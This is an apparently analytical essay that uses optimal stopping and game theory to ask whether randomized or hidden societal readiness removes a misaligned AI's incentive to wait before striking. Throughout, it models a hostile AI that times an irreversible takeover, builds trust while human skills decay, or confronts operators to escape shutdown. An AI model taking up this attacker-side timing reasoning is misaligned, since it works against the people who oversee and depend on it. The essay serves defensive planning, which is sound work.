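# Whether randomized readiness levels can remove an attacker's incentive to wait

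## What does it mean for an attacker to have no better moment than now?

Randomized readiness means randomly varying how well a society could cope without its automated systems, so that an enemy who knows about the practice still cannot predict when the society will be weak. Irregular patrols and random tax audits use the same idea. The enemy considered here is a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people who rely on it, though most of the reasoning would also apply to a hostile state or a well-placed saboteur. Few if any published works directly address whether randomized readiness can remove an attacker's incentive to wait. The tools for answering this come mostly from game theory and optimal stopping theory, which studies how to choose the best time to take a single action.

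An organisation that hands a task to an automated system tends to stop hiring and training people for it, and after some years nobody may be left who could take it back. According to *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), organisations that replace workers with AI save money immediately but weaken the human capabilities they will need later, and the loss of junior jobs threatens the supply of future experts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this gradual loss of capability through overdependence "enfeeblement" and describes it as self-reinforcing once it passes certain thresholds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence does not necessarily lead to disempowerment, and that disempowerment becomes permanent only if humans also lose every realistic means of regaining influence.

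A hostile AI would care a good deal about those means. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy argues that such an AI might wait years or decades because it isn't limited by a human lifespan. Meanwhile, it would gather resources and trust, and people would come to rely on it for infrastructure, security and even essential decisions, gradually becoming less able to respond. Whether waiting that long is worthwhile depends on how fast their ability to respond declines and how likely the AI is to lose its chance while it waits.

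### The model

The fallback is the people, skills and equipment that could keep critical functions going without the automated systems. Readiness, written r, is the share of critical functions that the fallback could carry at a given moment, from 0 to 1. The model also treats r as the probability that society withstands an attack, which is a substantial simplification. A country able to run 65 percent of its hospitals, ports and power stations by hand might still collapse without the other 35 percent, or might survive with far less than 65. Using one number for both keeps the arithmetic short but assumes that each extra point of readiness adds the same protection.

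The attacker gets a single strike, which it cannot take back, at a moment it chooses. If the strike succeeds, the attacker gains B. If it fails, the attacker loses C (its operators shut it down, say). The expected payoff of a strike is therefore

(1 − r)B − rC

The simplest examples set B = 1 and C = 0, and the payoff is then just 1 − r, the chance of success.

Waiting has a price. Operators may retrain or replace the system, or discover what it intends, and some other attacker may move first. The survival factor δ is the chance that the opportunity lasts one more period, combined with whatever preference the attacker has for earlier gains. A payoff k periods away is worth δ^k of its face value today, so with δ = 0.95 a payoff ten periods off loses about 40 percent. (Where time runs continuously, a hazard h, the rate at which the attacker loses its opportunity, plays the same part. Over one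 period δ = e^(−h), and 0.95 goes with a hazard of about 0.051.)

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives the nearest existing model, and builds a factor like δ into it. Saklakov's AI earns a fixed reward in every period it keeps working, faces a probability p of shutdown per period, and discounts the future by γ, so each further period counts for γ(1 − p) of the one before. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01 that comes to 0.98, and the AI can expect rewards worth about 50 periods of work if it stays cooperative. It may instead "confront" its operators at a one-time cost, after which it never faces shutdown again. Confrontation always succeeds in this model and the cost never changes, and Saklakov concludes that the AI will either confront at once or never do so. That seems right: if tomorrow looks exactly like today, delay has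 nothing to offer. But a footnote concedes that the analysis would become more complex if waiting raised the chance of success or lowered the cost, and falling readiness raises the chance of success. (Saklakov's AI also collects its reward while it waits. The model here leaves out any such income, which makes waiting look somewhat less attractive than it might be.)

What the attacker knows also matters. Readiness is hidden if the attacker knows only the rule that generates it, for instance "a new level every month, averaging 0.65", and visible if the attacker can also see the current level. A defender who picks the level at random, with fixed probabilities, is using what game theorists call a mixed strategy. A footballer does the same when choosing at random which side to aim a penalty kick, so the goalkeeper may know the odds but still not know the side.

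*Optimal Stopping and Applications*, an online textbook, replaces a payoff that the decision-maker cannot see when deciding with its expected value, given everything observed so far. This leaves each plan's expected return unchanged. So if readiness is hidden and averages 0.65, the attacker should value a strike at 0.35, whatever the true level is that day.

### The no-wait condition

The attacker has no better moment than now if no plan of waiting, however clever, has a higher expected discounted payoff than striking immediately. Checking every plan would be hopeless, since a plan can be almost anything ("hold off until the engineers go on strike, but give up on caution after 30 periods"). Fortunately one comparison is enough. Write S(t) for the strike payoff that the attacker expects at time t, given what it knows then. The no-wait condition is

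S(t) ≥ δ × E[S(t + 1) | what the attacker knows at t]

where E stands for the expected value. In words, today's payoff is at least δ times what the attacker expects tomorrow's to be. This has to hold in every situation the attacker can reach, including all the future ones.

This condition is enough to rule out any fixed delay because it holds in every period. It directly rules out waiting one period. Waiting two periods is no better, because the payoff from attacking two periods from now, discounted by one period, is worth no more than next period's payoff, which is itself worth no more than today's once discounted. The same reasoning applies to longer fixed delays.

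Backward induction extends the argument to plans that react to events. Suppose the attacker must strike or give up by a last date T. At T − 1, waiting for T is no better than striking, so the option to wait adds no value. We can therefore treat T − 1 as the last date and repeat the reasoning at T − 2, T − 3 and so on back to the present.

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a later chapter of the same textbook, proves the general result. Chow and Robbins introduced the notion of a "monotone" stopping problem in 1961. In such a problem, once stopping is better than continuing for one more step, it remains better at every later stage, whatever happens. The best possible rule is then to look just one step ahead. If there is no last date, the proof also requires that there be no large payoff in the far future. This condition holds when B and C are fixed and δ is below 1, because any sufficiently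 distant payoff is worth almost nothing today.

The no-wait condition holds exactly when the attacker's discounted payoff, δ^t × S(t), is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything so far, is at most its present value. Supermartingales model games that are fair or unfavourable to the player. Just as a gambler in such a game cannot come out ahead on average by choosing when to leave, the attacker cannot do better on average than striking now by choosing when to strike.

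The condition must hold in every situation, and *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives a small example of what goes wrong when it doesn't. Stopping yields 1 today, 0 tomorrow and 2 the day after. Someone who compares today only with tomorrow will stop at once and get 1, but waiting two days would yield 2. A society that doubled its emergency crews for a short exercise and then sent them all on leave would create the same pattern, and a defender who checked only the next day would miss the attacker's reason to wait.

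The attacker can also choose never to strike, which has a payoff of 0 in this model. In another of the chapter's examples, stopping yields 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, while never stopping yields 2. Every one-step comparison favours stopping, even though the best plan is never to stop. The remedy is to count any negative strike payoff as zero, because an attacker facing a loss would not strike. A negative payoff today with a chance of a positive one tomorrow then correctly counts as a reason to wait.

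### A decline on a schedule

This example is hypothetical, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy: B = 1, C = 0 and δ = 0.95. Readiness is 0.80 after a round of training. It falls by 0.03 each period as skills fade, reaching 0.50 after ten periods. In the next period, a new round of training restores it to 0.80. The attacker knows this timetable.

| Periods since the reset | Readiness | Payoff of striking now | Payoff of waiting for the low point |
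| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A strike just after a reset yields 0.20, while waiting for the low point yields 0.50 × 0.95^10, or about 0.30, which is half as much again even after a 40 percent loss from waiting. The attacker does better by waiting at every point of the cycle except the low point itself. If the attacker's opportunity is equally likely to open at any of the eleven points, striking immediately yields 0.35 on average, and waiting for the low point yields about 0.39.

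Now let the society keep the same average readiness, 0.65, but draw the level afresh each period and keep it secret. A strike is worth 0.35 at all times. Putting it off by one period cuts that to 0.33, and a second period cuts it to 0.32, so the attacker gains nothing by waiting. (Readiness held steady at 0.65 would have the same effect, which any case for randomizing will have to answer.)

The change does not help against every attacker. An attacker whose opportunity opens just after a reset could get at most 0.30 under the timetable but gets 0.35 under the secret draws. Attackers also do better under the secret draws at the next three starting points, though by shrinking margins. The society does better under them at the other seven.

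Readiness can also satisfy the condition without randomness if it declines slowly enough. With δ = 0.95, the strike payoff can grow by a factor of up to 1/0.95, or about 5.3 percent, per period before waiting becomes worthwhile. In the example it grows by 15 percent in the first period, from 0.20 to 0.23. If readiness fell from 0.80 to 0.50 over eighteen periods rather than ten, by about 0.01 a period at first and faster towards the end, the attacker would have no reason to wait, even knowing the timetable. The limit on each drop is tightest when readiness is high, because the attacker's chance of success is then small. A drop from 0.95 to 0.94 raises that chance by a fifth.

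### Three aims that are easy to confuse

A defender might want to remove the gain from waiting, lower the attacker's best payoff, or make every strike unattractive. Achieving one of these goals does not necessarily achieve the others.

A society whose readiness is stuck at 0.10 satisfies the no-wait condition perfectly, yet an attacker that strikes today has a 90 percent chance of success. In a second society, readiness slides predictably from 0.95 to 0.85 in ten equal steps and then resets. Right after a reset, waiting nearly doubles the attacker's payoff, from 0.05 to 0.09, but even the best moment in the cycle is worth only 0.15. Most people would rather live in the second society. As long as a strike is worth more than zero, removing the reason to wait may just make the attacker strike sooner.

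Making every strike unattractive depends on the cost of failure. A strike has a negative expected payoff when (1 − r)B is less than rC, which works out to

r > B/(B + C)

If C = 0, only a readiness of 1 deters a strike. Suppose instead that C = 0.6 in the scheduled example. A strike at the low point still has an expected payoff of 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, so the attacker waits for that moment and then strikes. With secret draws around 0.65, the expected payoff is 0.35 − 0.39 = −0.04, and the attacker never strikes. Evening out the attacker's expected payoff over time can therefore sometimes achieve all three aims at once, but only for a limited range of C. At C = 0.5 the secret draws no longer deter a strike, and when C is above 1 the schedule is enough to deter one.

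Saklakov derives the same kind of threshold. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the AI confronts its operators if the loss from confrontation is below about 48.75 periods' worth of reward, and cooperates if the loss is higher. Saklakov's AI incurs this loss even when it wins, whereas C applies only to an attacker that fails.

### Four reasons to wait

An attacker may expect a better moment later because:

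1. readiness declines predictably, as in the scheduled example;
2. readiness fluctuates by chance, and the attacker can hold out for a low level;
3. dependence grows, so that the same success is worth more later on;
4. the attacker itself grows stronger, so that the same readiness protects less.

Secret random draws around a constant average deal with the predictable decline, but if the secret leaks, their chance fluctuations can give an attacker a reason to wait. An attacker that can see the level faces the same choice as the house-seller in *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, with a day of low readiness corresponding to a high offer. The seller receives daily offers from a known distribution, each further day costs a fixed amount, and the seller has to weigh a middling offer in hand against a better one that will eventually come.

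Growing dependence on AI raises B, what the attacker stands to win. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a possible future in which AI systems make a rising share of economic decisions while people remain wealthy in absolute terms, which may mask the shift. Each year, an attacker would gain more by seizing such an economy, even if nobody's skills had declined. In the model, B grows by a factor G each period. With constant readiness and C = 0, the attacker does better by waiting whenever δG exceeds 1, even if the level of readiness is hidden.

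Saklakov's footnote covers the case where the attacker grows more capable, and the patient AI that Yampolskiy describes is an extreme version of it. This growth raises the strike payoff just as a fall in readiness would. Suppose a fallback would defeat 65 percent of strikes this period but only 60 percent next period, because the attacker has found new ways round it. No one has lost a skill, and the society's own drills would show nothing wrong. But the strike payoff rises from 0.35 now to 0.40 next period, which is worth 0.38 after discounting. The attacker should therefore wait, however well the society keeps its draws secret.

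## Does hidden random readiness beat a steady level with the same average?

Hidden random readiness does not beat a steady level with the same average, as long as the chance of withstanding a strike is proportional to readiness. The attacker's payoff from striking is 0.35 whether a society holds its readiness at 0.65 all the time or secretly draws a new level every month around that average. The attacker has no reason to wait in either case.

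The strike payoff, (1 − r)B − rC, is linear in r, so its expected value depends only on the average of r. Compared with a steady 0.65, a month at 0.80 adds as much protection for the second society as a month at 0.50 removes. For any B and C, levels that average 0.65 give the same expected payoff whether they stay within a point of that average or jump between 0 and 1. The draws don't have to be independent either. If each level lasted a whole year, an attacker that saw none of them would still expect 0.35 from a strike in any month.

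So the secret draws did better than the ten-period timetable because they had no timetable, and a constant level has none either. A constant level also needs no secrecy, since an attacker that learns today's figure has learned nothing it can use. On this model, a defender who can hold readiness steady may as well do so. (Whether a society can do that with human skills, which fade between refreshers, is another matter.)

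### A fallback that works only above a threshold

Protection may not be proportional to readiness, though. Restarting a power grid, for example, takes a minimum number of trained people. With fewer, the restart fails, and well above that number, extra people add little.

Suppose a strike fails if readiness is at least 0.8 and succeeds otherwise, so readiness is no longer the chance of withstanding a strike. A society that can sustain an average readiness of only 0.4, and holds it steady, withstands no strikes. If it instead tosses a secret coin each period and sets readiness at 0.8 on heads and 0 on tails, its average is still 0.4, but it withstands half of all strikes.

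No other scheme with an average readiness of 0.4 does better. To withstand a share p of strikes, the society must be at 0.8 or above for a share p of the time. Its average readiness is then at least 0.8p, so p can't exceed 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

The coin toss has a variance of 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.16. With less spread, such as a toss between 0.6 and 0.2, readiness never reaches the threshold. More spread wastes readiness. A society that is fully ready 40 percent of the time and wholly unready otherwise has a variance of 0.24 and withstands only 40 percent of strikes, because readiness above 0.8 adds no protection. Even with the same average and variance as the coin toss, a society can do worse. One that is at 1 about 31 percent of the time and at 0.13 otherwise matches the coin toss on both measures but withstands only 31 percent of strikes.

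| Average readiness | Strikes withstood, steady level | Strikes withstood, best hidden draws | Variance of those draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0% | 25% | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 50% | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 75% | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If readiness averages 0.8 or more, a steady level withstands every attack, so varying it can't help and may hurt. For example, a coin toss between 1 and 0.6 also averages 0.8, but it loses half the time.

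The coin toss doesn't reduce the incentive to wait, because a steady level of 0.4 already gives the attacker none. The attacker's expected payoff in every period is 1 against the steady level and 0.5 against the toss, so it gains nothing by waiting in either case. The toss does lower the payoff of a strike, and may also deter one if the attacker would lose more from failure than it would gain from success. A steady 0.4 deters no attacker at any value of C.

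This works only if the attacker doesn't know how the coin fell, since otherwise it would strike on tails. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) model a contest over several periods in which the defender may disclose its position truthfully, keep it secret or lie about it, and find that secrecy and deception can provide more security for the same money. The defender also needs to know roughly where the threshold is. If it is at 0.85, a defender who tosses between 0.8 and 0 loses every time. Aiming for 0.9 on the good days leaves a margin, but lowers protection by about six percentage points if 0.8 would have been enough.

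### The general rule

A curve can show the chance of withstanding a strike at each readiness level from 0 to 1. A string pulled tight over the top of the curve, from its left end to its right end, would follow the curve's concave envelope. The envelope's height at any average readiness is the highest chance of withstanding a strike that hidden random draws with that average can achieve.

Where the string touches the curve, a steady level is best. Where the string runs above the curve, the defender does better by choosing at random between the two levels where it touches the curve on either side. This works because mixing two levels gives an average result on the straight line between their points on the curve.

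If the chance of withstanding a strike is proportional to readiness, random and steady levels with the same average do equally well. If the chance is 0 below a readiness of 0.8 and 1 from there up, a steady 0.4 withstands no strikes, while a coin toss between 0 and 0.8 withstands half of them, the most that any random mix with that average can achieve. If the first few trained people provide most of the protection, any variation does worse than a steady level with the same average. For example, if the chance of withstanding a strike equals the square root of readiness, a steady 0.4 withstands 63 percent of strikes and the coin toss only 45 percent.

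A real defender probably wouldn't know the threshold exactly, which smooths the jump. Suppose the threshold is most likely to be near 0.5 but could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so that readiness r withstands a strike with probability 3r² − 2r³. This curve is S-shaped, and the string touches it at 0 and from 0.75 upwards. At an average of 0.4, a steady level withstands 35 percent of strikes, while the best random mix, 0.75 slightly more than half the time and 0 otherwise, withstands 45 percent. At an average of 0.65, the figures are 72 and 73 percent, a gain that would hardly justify the effort of keeping readiness secret. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the curve becomes the straight line again.

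The attacker may also choose how much force to bring, which changes the threshold. The usual model for this is the General Lotto game, which *General Lotto Games with Scouts* (2024) credits to Hart, who solved it in 2008. Two players each commit an amount of resources, the larger amount wins, and each player must stay within budget only on average. According to *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty* (2021), a player with average budget a wins a/(2b) of the time against a player with a larger average budget b, if both play optimally.

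With 0.4 for the society and 0.5 for the attacker, that comes to 40 percent. Steady readiness of 0.4 would do much worse, because an attacker that knew about it could bring 0.41 every time and always win. The society gets its 40 percent by being completely unready a fifth of the time and otherwise choosing a level uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

I would be a mistake to lean on this figure too heavily.

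An average budget suits a society that draws a new level every month, but not an attacker with a single strike, which can't offset a strong attack with weaker ones. If the attacker's strength is fixed, the game becomes the threshold example again. A society also can't train and dismiss a workforce from one month to the next. *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations* (2026) analyses a version of the game that restricts how one player may randomize, which is closer to that situation.

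### Announced and unannounced enforcement

Economists have studied the same geometry in settings where the authorities want to influence many people who each make a small decision. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding drivers as a metaphor for pupils facing an exam. Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated when the desired behaviour is difficult, so the school should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test requires.

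For example, suppose a road has ten stretches, the police can patrol one of them, and the fine is 100. If the patrol's position is secret, speeding on any stretch carries an expected fine of 10. Drivers who gain 5 per stretch from speeding will then slow down everywhere, but if the police announced the position, they would slow down only there and speed on the other nine stretches. Drivers who gain 20 per stretch will speed everywhere if the position is secret, but will slow down on the patrolled stretch if it is announced.

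*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) works out the best policy in general. In its opening example, 50 of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has an even chance of escaping a check, so all 50 would-be offenders commit crimes. If they announce that they will check just the 50 brown-eyed citizens, only the 25 blue-eyed would-be offenders commit crimes.

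In the full model, each citizen compares the gain from a crime with the chance of a check multiplied by the penalty. Plotting the crime rate against the intensity of policing gives a curve, and the string goes under it because the police want a low crime rate. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police generally need at most two intensities. They also show that a somewhat larger budget should enlarge the group under the crackdown and leave both intensities unchanged. (Similarly, if the average in the threshold example rises from 0.4 to 0.5, readiness on good days stays at 0.8, but those days come up five times in eight.) Lazear's scheme of announcing some topics and testing only those fixes the lower intensity at zero, and Eeckhout and colleagues criticise this choice as usually suboptimal.

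They then apply the theory to police records from the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, covering 2000 to mid-2003 and more than six million passing vehicles. The police had two radar machines for five stretches of highway. They announced some controls through newspapers, radio and the internet, naming a stretch and a six-hour window but not the direction or the machine's exact position. They fixed the schedule at least a month ahead, in a fairly mechanical rotation, so it could not respond to bad weather or heavy traffic.

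On the A14, one of the two main highways, a driver had about a 24 percent chance of passing through a control during an announced window and under 2 percent otherwise. Announcements cut the share of drivers speeding by 8 to 19 percent there and by 5 to 16 percent on the A10, depending on the statistical model. These reductions are relative, and only 3 to 5 percent of drivers were speeding to begin with. The third road, the R4, had only 11 announced controls in the whole period, and after adjusting for traffic, season and time of day, the estimated effect there is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

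A budget increase allowed a further test. The police issued about 34,000 tickets in 2000 and 78,000 in 2002, while announced controls rose from 66 to 337. The intensity of an announced control hardly changed, as the theory predicts. But on the A14, the chance of a control on days with no announcement anywhere roughly doubled, from 1.1 to 2.4 percent, which fits the theory less well. Eeckhout and colleagues also acknowledge that because the police used only two main intensities, the data can't show the shape of the curve between them. The records are good evidence that drivers respond to an announced risk, but weaker evidence that a crackdown was the best use of the radar. Bauernschuster and Rekers (2019) report in *Speed Limit Enforcement and Road Safety* that one-day monitoring operations, announced through media campaigns, reduce traffic accidents.

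Announcing periods of high readiness would still be a bad idea against an attacker that chooses its moment, because the attacker would just strike in a different month. Crackdowns work only if people can't easily move from the heavily policed group to the other one. Citizens can't change their eye colour, and a Belgian driver avoiding the radar would have to take slow country roads or travel hours earlier or later.

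Police must announce a crackdown because it works through what drivers believe when they decide. In the threshold example, the effect comes from what happens after the strike, so the attacker needn't know anything about the current level. Surprise also seems to help police where offenders can move. Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers* describes an experiment in Rajasthan, India, in which police set up unannounced checkpoints. Drunk drivers had been taking other routes to avoid checks, and randomizing the time and place made this much harder. Night-time accidents fell by 17 percent and deaths by 25 percent.

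### Many sites

A society's fallback is spread over many hospitals, ports and power stations, whose readiness could vary separately. Suppose there are 100 equally important sites, each independently ready half the time. The share of sites that are ready then averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, and lies between 0.40 and 0.60 about 96 percent of the time. An attacker that strikes every site at once therefore faces a nearly steady level of readiness, while one that strikes a single site has an even chance of finding it ready. If the same 50 sites were always the ready ones, the attacker could pick one of the others and be sure of success.

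*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) studies a defender of this kind, who chooses which links of a network to monitor while an attacker chooses its routes. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the current choice, and every choice that might be drawn is within the defender's resources. If the attacker could see the choice first, randomizing would do no better than the best fixed choice. A society could do the same by picking exactly 50 of its 100 sites at random each month, which would keep the total steady and the locations secret.

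Randomizing each site independently doesn't help if the threshold applies to the total, because the variations average out. With 100 sites, each ready 40 percent of the time, a ready share of 0.8 is about eight standard deviations above the average, so in practice it never happens. To reproduce the coin toss, 80 sites would have to be ready together and then unready together. If each site has its own threshold, such as a control room that needs four fifths of its crew, separate tosses work well, and about half the sites hold at any time.

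A shared cause, such as a budget cut or a common training company, can also link the sites unintentionally. If readiness has a correlation of just 0.1 between every pair of sites, the standard deviation of the total rises from 0.05 to about 0.17. Adding sites barely helps. With 10,000 sites the standard deviation would still be about 0.16, compared with 0.005 if they were independent. This matters a great deal to a society that relies on staying above a threshold. At an average of 0.9, a hundred independent sites stay above 0.8 more than 99 percent of the time. If a shared cause instead disables all of them at once a tenth of the time, the average is the same but one strike in ten succeeds.

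An attacker also has a reason to wait again if they can predict a shared cause of low readiness. Suppose a public holiday cuts every site's chance of being ready from 0.5 to 0.3, and protection is proportional to readiness. With δ = 0.95, an attacker does better by waiting for the holiday if it is at most six periods away.

### Even stakes

What an attacker stands to win can be kept steady, as well as readiness. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asks when a government should use up a means of surprise, such as a double agent or a cracked code, and when it should save it for a more important event. The model takes the stakes of each event as given, but Axelrod says in a footnote that treaty writers can sometimes design a treaty's stages so that the stakes are relatively uniform and neither side ever reaches a point where a surprise breach is worthwhile. Axelrod's examples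 are staged withdrawals and some staged arms-control agreements.

The same could apply to a society that plans to hand more of its work to automated systems. Suppose readiness is constant, C = 0 and δ = 0.95, and the handover will double B on a known date. An attacker up to 13 periods away from that date would do better to wait for it. If the society instead spreads the handover over 14 periods, with B growing by about 5.1 percent in each, the attacker never gains by waiting. However, both B and the payoff from a strike still double by the end.

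## What if the attacker can see the current level?

If the attacker can see the current level of readiness, random variation gives it a reason to wait for a day when readiness is low.

Suppose readiness is 0.8 or 0.4 with equal chances each period, and as before B = 1, C = 0 and δ = 0.95. A strike is worth 0.2 on a strong day and 0.6 on a weak one, so an attacker that can't see the level expects 0.40 from striking at any time. An attacker that can see it does better to strike only on weak days. Write V for the value of this plan before the attacker has seen today's level. Half the time the day is weak, and the attacker gets 0.6. Otherwise it waits a period and faces the same prospects again, which are worth 0.95V today. So

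V = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95V

and V is about 0.57. On a strong day, waiting is worth 0.54 and striking only 0.2. If δ reflects nothing but the risk of losing the opportunity, V is also the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds, so letting it see the level raises that chance from 40 to 57 percent. A steady 0.6 would have kept it at 40 percent, visible or not.

The job-seeker in QuantEcon's *Job Search I*, a chapter of an online course, does best with the same plan as the house-seller, which is to set a minimum and take the first offer that meets it. The attacker should likewise set a maximum level of readiness and strike the first time the level is no higher than that. If readiness were equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, the attacker would strike at about 0.54 or below, pass up roughly two days in three and have an expected payoff of 0.48. Spreading the levels further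 apart around the same average never hurts such an attacker, who can strike on the better days and wait out the worse ones.

### Waiting for high stakes

Axelrod's 1979 model of surprise has the same structure, except that the stakes vary rather than the defences. Someone who controls a double agent can see how important the current event is, but knows only the odds for later ones. Axelrod illustrates this with a die game in which the player can accept a roll or try again. Accepting the first roll yields $7 on average. Waiting for a two or better yields $7.80, a three or better $8.25, a four or better $8, and a five or better $6, while waiting for a six loses $3. (These figures match a game that pays $3 a point and charges $3.50 a roll.) The best strategy is therefore to reject only ones and twos.

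Axelrod shows that a threshold rule of this kind, "use the resource if the stakes are at least this high", is the best possible in the model. It may not be the best if today's stakes affect the odds for tomorrow's. For example, waiting might be better on a day with fairly high stakes if very high stakes tend to follow the next day.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapt the model to cyberattacks. Their attacker holds a "resource", meaning some way into a target's computers, and may be able to use it more than once. Persistence, P, is the probability that the resource will still work next period if the attacker leaves it alone. Stealth, S, is the probability that it will still work if the attacker uses it now. The attacker sees the current stakes, knows the distribution of future ones and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach a threshold T. The value of the resource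 is then

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

where p is the probability that the stakes reach T in a given period, G is the average stakes when they do, and w is the discount factor. The first term covers the periods in which the attacker uses the resource, collects G and keeps the resource with probability S. The second covers the periods in which it waits. Solving for V gives

V = pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

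and the attacker picks the T that makes this largest.

Axelrod and Iliev work this out for stakes set by the roll of a die, with w = 0.9 and stealth equal to half of persistence.

| Persistence | Best threshold | Value of the resource |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 1 (use at once) | 3.66 to 4.27 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 2 | 4.52 to 5.27 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 3 | 5.77 to 6.52 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 7.69 |

Higher stealth, by contrast, lowers the best threshold, because an attacker that can probably use its resource again has little reason to save it. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold is 3 while stealth is at or below 0.4, but falls to 2 at 0.5 and to 1 at 0.7.

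If the attacker can strike only once, then S = 0 and wP takes the place of δ. Such an attacker is more patient than most in the table. With δ = 0.95, it should wait for a five or a six, which is worth 5.0 on average, compared with 3.5 for taking the first roll.

If the stakes never change, Axelrod and Iliev find that the attacker should use its resource as soon and for as long as possible. Their examples are thieves of credit card data and perhaps terrorists bent on causing harm. But in international affairs, a few events matter far more than the rest. They model such uneven stakes with a die whose faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and report that more skewed stakes raise the threshold for using the resource. For a single strike with δ = 0.95, the attacker should wait for a 32, which gives an expected payoff of 25.6, compared with 10.5 for striking at once.

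Even when a society hides its readiness level, an attacker can have a reason to wait if it can see when a strike would be worth more. Suppose the level is secret and averages 0.65, but in one period out of ten, at random, a crisis that everyone can see doubles the value of a successful strike. A strike is worth 0.35 in normal times and 0.70 in a crisis, and an attacker that waits for a crisis can expect about 0.46. To remove this reason to wait, the society would have to raise its average readiness to about 0.73 during crises, when its staff are likely to be busiest.

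Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to four historical cases. Stuxnet, the computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, relied on four previously unknown software flaws. Its persistence was probably low, since fixing some of those flaws could have made it unusable. It escaped detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high. Under the model, these conditions favor using a weapon early, as Stuxnet's makers apparently did. China's halt of rare-earth exports in 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained trawler captain, was inconsistent with the model. China controlled 97 percent of world exports and could probably have kept that position for years, but after the halt, importing countries invested in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for something more important.

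These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because Axelrod and Iliev judge persistence, stealth and stakes after the event and blame bad timing when an attacker doesn't behave as predicted. Their warning to defenders doesn't depend on the cases. A country shouldn't judge its vulnerability by what happens when little is at stake, because an attacker may already have the means to strike and be saving them for when more is at stake.

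### The limit on the highest level

How much visible variation can a society allow before waiting pays? If it draws a new level each period, independently of the last, the attacker always expects tomorrow's payoff to be 1 minus the mean, whatever it sees today. The no-wait condition requires today's payoff to be at least δ times that. The hardest level to satisfy this at is the highest one, where a strike is worth least:

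1 − highest level ≥ δ(1 − mean)

This rearranges to

highest level − mean ≤ (1 − δ)(1 − mean)

With δ = 0.95 and a mean of 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, so readiness may never go above 0.62. This small margin grows to 0.04 if δ is 0.90 and shrinks to 0.004 if δ is 0.99. It also shrinks as the mean rises, to 0.005 at a mean of 0.9 with δ = 0.95.

There is no separate limit on the lowest level. A society could be at 0.62 about 97 percent of the time and at 0 the remaining 3 percent, for a mean of 0.6. An attacker that saw 0.62 would gain nothing by waiting for the level to drop to 0. The drop would be worth 1 to the attacker, but it would take 31 periods to arrive on average, and by then the attacker would probably have lost its chance.

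So variance is a poor measure of how much an attacker can gain by waiting. The society with rare collapses has a variance of 0.012. A society that chooses between levels of 0.65 and 0.55 by coin toss has the same mean and about a fifth of the variance, but it breaks the limit. An attacker that waits for 0.55 expects 0.43 rather than 0.40.

This is consistent with the finding that rare, large stakes make an attacker patient, because patience depends on how far the attacker's worst day falls below its average day. In the doubling die, the 32 comes up once in six rolls and pulls the average up to 10.5, far above most of the other faces. Collapses that happen 3 percent of the time barely move the average, so they can be severe without much widening the gap between the worst day and the average day.

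Relying on rare collapses would still be dangerous, because the defender has to know how patient the attacker is. If δ is 0.99 rather than the assumed 0.95, an attacker that waits for the collapse expects 0.77, nearly double what the defender planned for. With the coin toss between 0.65 and 0.55, the same attacker would expect only 0.45.

There is little evidence on δ. Axelrod and Iliev cite research finding that only about 3 to 5 percent of the vulnerabilities found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers were independently rediscovered within three years. An opportunity that lasted as well as those vulnerabilities would have an annual survival factor between 0.98 and 0.99, ignoring any preference for earlier gains. Even with a single draw a year, a society averaging 0.6 could then go no higher than about 0.607. Browser flaws may be a poor guide to how long an AI's opportunity lasts, because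 operators replace AI systems for many reasons unrelated to finding a threat. Axelrod and Iliev also expect persistence to fall as the market for undisclosed flaws grows, because more people will look for flaws and rediscover them. They expect attackers to respond by using the flaws they have sooner.

A cost of failure makes the limit tighter. With C above 0, the allowance becomes

(1 − δ) × [B/(B + C) − mean]

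as long as the mean is below B/(B + C), the level that deters a strike. At a mean of 0.6, a cost of just 0.25 halves the allowance from 0.02 to 0.01. Failure is most likely on strong days, so an attacker that fears it has more reason to avoid them.

Making the level visible can even cause attacks that hiding it would deter. In the coin toss between 0.8 and 0.4, suppose the attacker loses as much from a failed strike as it gains from a successful one, so that C = 1. If the level is hidden, a strike has an expected payoff of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the attacker never strikes. If the level is visible, a strike on a day when it is 0.4 has an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the attacker waits for such a day.

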